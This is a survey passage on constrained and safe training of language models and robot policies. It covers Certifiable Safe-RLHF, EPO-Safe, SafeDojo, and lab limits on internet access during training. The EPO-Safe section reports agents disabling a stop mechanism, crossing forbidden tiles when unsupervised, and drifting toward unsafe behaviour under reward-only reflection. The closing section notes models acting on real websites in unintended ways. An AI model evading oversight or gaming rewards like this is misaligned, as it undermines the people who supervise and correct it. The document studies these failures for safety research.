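Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the multiplier needs constant adjustment and ensures safety only on average over training. They replace it with a fixed penalty that applies only above the budget. With J_R and J_C for the average reward and cost, the two methods maximise:

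Safe RLHF: J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ adjusted during training

Certifiable Safe-RLHF: J_R − λ · max(0, J_C − d), with λ fixed

Unlike an ordinary fixed fine, this penalty can make the delivery robot split its trips between the two routes. Suppose the budget is 2 and the designer fines only the excess of average cost over 2, at λ = 1. Always taking the short route then scores 10 − 3 = 7, never taking it scores 6, and taking it on 40% of trips scores 7.6 with no fine. The 40% split scores best for any λ above 0.8. The penalty is also at full strength from the first update, so it doesn't lag behind rising cost as a multiplier does.

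The guarantee depends on how large λ is. If R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, the theorem states that

λ ≥ R_max/ε  implies  J_C ≤ d + ε

The cost in this method runs from 0 to 1. If rewards can reach 10 and the designer accepts an excess of 0.05, λ must be at least 200. The proof assumes that the best safe policy has a reward of at least zero, although the theorem allows negative rewards. Correcting for this doubles the required λ to 400.

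Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate value of λ by experiment, without using R_max. When they tried λ = 30, their cost model scored every response as safe, but many responses became much less helpful.

"Certifiable" therefore applies only to the average score from a learned cost model, and only if the policy maximises the formula exactly, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee. Pandit and colleagues state that the objective doesn't enforce safety for each response. The cost model can also be wrong. Of 898 responses from the trained model that the cost model classified as safe, human reviewers judged 56 (6%) unsafe.

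A different procedure has a stronger guarantee. The model writes several candidate responses, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after the penalty. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the penalty weight λ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee applies to each chosen response, but still only to its score from the cost model. In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates per prompt, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

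#### Which part made the difference

The second objection is that the cost model can score a harmless response as harmful. Suppose people always judge one harmless response slightly more harmful than another. Each comparison pushes the first response's score up, while its "safe" label pushes the score below zero. In an example by Pandit and colleagues, two comparisons per label are enough to push the score just above zero, so the response counts as harmful. In real data, comparisons with worse responses would push the score back down, so the problem may be less common than the example suggests.

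Their own cost model learns only from labels of "safe" or "unsafe". On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, it wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe responses and missed 8 of 534 unsafe ones. The Safe RLHF cost model caught every unsafe response but also flagged 422 of the safe ones, for an accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported 85% to 96% for their cost models. This gap makes the comparison hard to trust, though a different model version or threshold could explain it.

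The two papers also differ on whether labels are enough. Dai and colleagues tried using a safety classifier as the cost function and found it much less effective than their combination of rankings and labels.

Pandit and colleagues separated the effects of the cost model and the penalty by training a language model with each combination. Human evaluators judged the responses:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
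|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the cost model helped more than changing the penalty, and changing both helped far more than the separate gains would suggest. The test prompts came from the same collection as the new cost model's training data, which gave that model an advantage. A larger comparison, on 1,172 prompts from that collection, found a much smaller improvement over Safe RLHF than the table suggests. People preferred the new method 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half.

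Later work has changed the constraint in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and replaces the plain average with a limit that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its response.

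### Safety rules written from danger warnings

A language model that acts through software tools can do harm while it learns, for example by overwriting a database. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, introduced EPO-Safe, a method in which such an agent writes its own safety rules. The model's weights stay fixed, and the only thing that changes is a short list of rules in its prompt. Each round has three steps:

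1. The model plans and carries out three episodes under its current rules.
2. It receives its reward and a one-bit warning for each dangerous step, which marks the step as dangerous but gives no reason.
3. It looks for patterns in the episodes and rewrites the rules, with at most ten in total.

The aim is to maximize reward without receiving any warnings, so the constraint has a budget of zero. Gallego tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five small grids, using three seeds. In one grid, a box blocks the direct path to the goal, and pushing it into a corner does permanent damage that the visible reward does not count. After one round, the model had written that boxes are dangerous to enter "from the north" but safe from the west.

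The table gives the number of dangerous steps in each round for Sonnet. The "reward only" agent also rewrote its rules after each round, but it never received the warnings. The EPO-Safe figures come from a single seed.

| Dangerous behaviour | EPO-Safe, rounds 1–3 | Reward only, rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box into a corner | 2, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Disabling a mechanism that can stop the agent | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 2 |
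| Crossing a forbidden tile when no supervisor is present | 3, 0, 0 | Not reported |
| Driving around a track the wrong way | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 30, 45 |
| Picking up an item that makes later actions random | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

EPO-Safe took 11 dangerous steps in this run, all in the first round, compared with thousands of crashes in the driving experiments. This suggests that pretrained knowledge can greatly reduce the number of violations an agent needs to learn from. However, these grids are tiny, and Gallego didn't train a conventional constrained algorithm on them for comparison.

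The other seeds were less consistent. On the supervisor task, Sonnet's median score in the final round was 25 out of 41, although the text gives its score as 41. One Gemini run on the track still had 26 dangerous steps in its last round. When Gallego gave a single warning per episode instead of marking the steps, Sonnet still ended with safe behaviour on the three grids tested, but it took 45 dangerous steps in one earlier round on the track.

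#### Reflection on reward alone

Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. In the clearest example, the track, the agent started with a safe policy and ended with a very unsafe one. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent had become worse at its task.

The full results don't support such a general conclusion. Gallego also built five text scenarios, such as migrating a database or handling support tickets, and compared the reward-only agent with an agent whose prompt never changed. Across all ten tasks and both models, the reward-only agent's median score on the hidden safety measure was better in nine of 20 comparisons, the same in seven and worse in four. Reflecting on reward often helped when the danger also lowered the visible reward, as the item that randomised later actions did.

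The reward-only agent also received misleading information about whether its behaviour was safe. After every episode, its prompt included a statement that there had been no safety warnings, even if the agent had just done something dangerous. A fairer control would have left out this statement.

#### False alarms and missed dangers

A real monitor would sometimes be wrong, so Gallego added false alarms to as many as half of all safe steps. He told the model in its prompt that warnings might be noisy. At the highest noise level, safety scores fell by 15% on average. Two grids were unaffected, while the score on the supervisor task fell by 59%.

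A small amount of noise did more damage than a large amount. With false alarms on only 5% of safe steps, the agent on the track scored −0.5 times its normal score. Even if the other four grids were unaffected, the average loss would be 30%, twice the loss at 50% noise. Gallego suggests that occasional false alarms misled the model, while frequent ones made it look for repeated patterns. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

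Every real danger still triggered a warning in these tests. Gallego expects missed warnings to be more harmful, which fits the unflagged shortcuts. Like constraints inferred from demonstrations, the rules can cover only hazards that appear in the data. People can read and correct the rules, but someone still has to recognise danger when it occurs. Gallego argues that this is easier than writing the rule, because a reviewer can see that an action went wrong without being able to explain when it would have been safe.

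### Robot policies trained in predicted video

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. SafeVLA, from 2025, trains such a model with a reward, a cost and a budget. It is model-free, so it learns about collisions from the results of its own actions. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this trial and error into a world model that predicts video. Training works as follows:

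1. The policy proposes 16 sequences of movements for the same image and instruction.
2. The world model predicts the resulting video, eight steps at a time.
3. One network scores the predicted frames for progress on the task. Another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.
4. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities.
5. Training favours sequences with more reward and less cost than the rest of the group. The weight on cost, λ, rises when the group's average cost is above 0.2.

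No designer has to write the cost function, but the networks need examples of collisions. SafeDojo used 1,500 simulated recordings for each of four groups of tasks. Half of them contained a collision, which makes 3,000 recordings with collisions before the policy started to learn. The policy's own training added no more recordings of collisions.

The budget also allows some contact. A sequence with three steps on which a collision is certain and no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting this budget in predicted video doesn't establish that the robot meets a safety constraint in use.

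The experiments used a simulated robot arm among obstacles. Level I places the obstacles near the target object. Level II places them along the arm's path, and none of the methods trained on this level. The starting policy, OpenVLA-OFT, learned only from collision-free demonstrations. AEGIS, a safety filter from *VLSA* (2025), corrects the policy's actions with a control barrier function. The last column is the share of completed tasks that involved a collision, calculated from the other two columns.

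| Method | Tasks completed, Level I / II | Completed without a collision, Level I / II | Completed tasks with a collision, Level I / II |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52% / 52% | 39% / 43% | 25% / 17% |
| AEGIS | 32% / 33% | 29% / 31% | 12% / 8% |
| SafeVLA | 54% / 57% | 45% / 50% | 17% / 12% |
| SafeDojo | 65% / 57% | 53% / 50% | 17% / 13% |

On Level I, SafeDojo completed more tasks without a collision than SafeVLA, but only because it completed more tasks overall. With either method, about one in six completed tasks involved a collision. On Level II, the two methods were practically equal. SafeDojo's main safety advantage over SafeVLA is therefore that its policy learns without causing further collisions, not that the finished policy collides less. AEGIS had the lowest share of collisions but completed far fewer tasks. These collision rates are consistent with the objection in *VLSA*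 that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective.

The adjustable multiplier may have contributed little. On one task, the safe completion rate was 46% with a fixed λ and 48% when λ could change. The starting value mattered much more, with rates of 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training used at most 100 updates, and each changed λ only slightly, so the designers were in effect still choosing the penalty weight by hand.

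On a real robot, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts at five tasks, and completed 70% without a collision. These were the best averages of the methods tested, but there were few trials.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the average cost with reachability, as FISOR does. A vision-language model scores safety using a written rubric, so nobody has to label costs by hand. Across five benchmarks, the method reduced total cost by 57% on average. As with CLIP, researchers would need to check whether the scores respond to the hazards themselves.

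### Limiting what a model can reach

AI companies have also reduced the harm from exploration by restricting what their models can reach. In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that, after a series of incidents and a pause in training, OpenAI had stopped giving its frontier models internet access during training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described keeping models in isolated environments during research, with a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also wants developers to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations in October, after its *Investigating unintended model actions in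 our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in unintended ways. Anthropic judged the impact of those cases to be minimal. These restrictions apply from the first step of training and don't depend on a correct cost function. However, a model trained or tested on imitation websites may behave differently on real ones.
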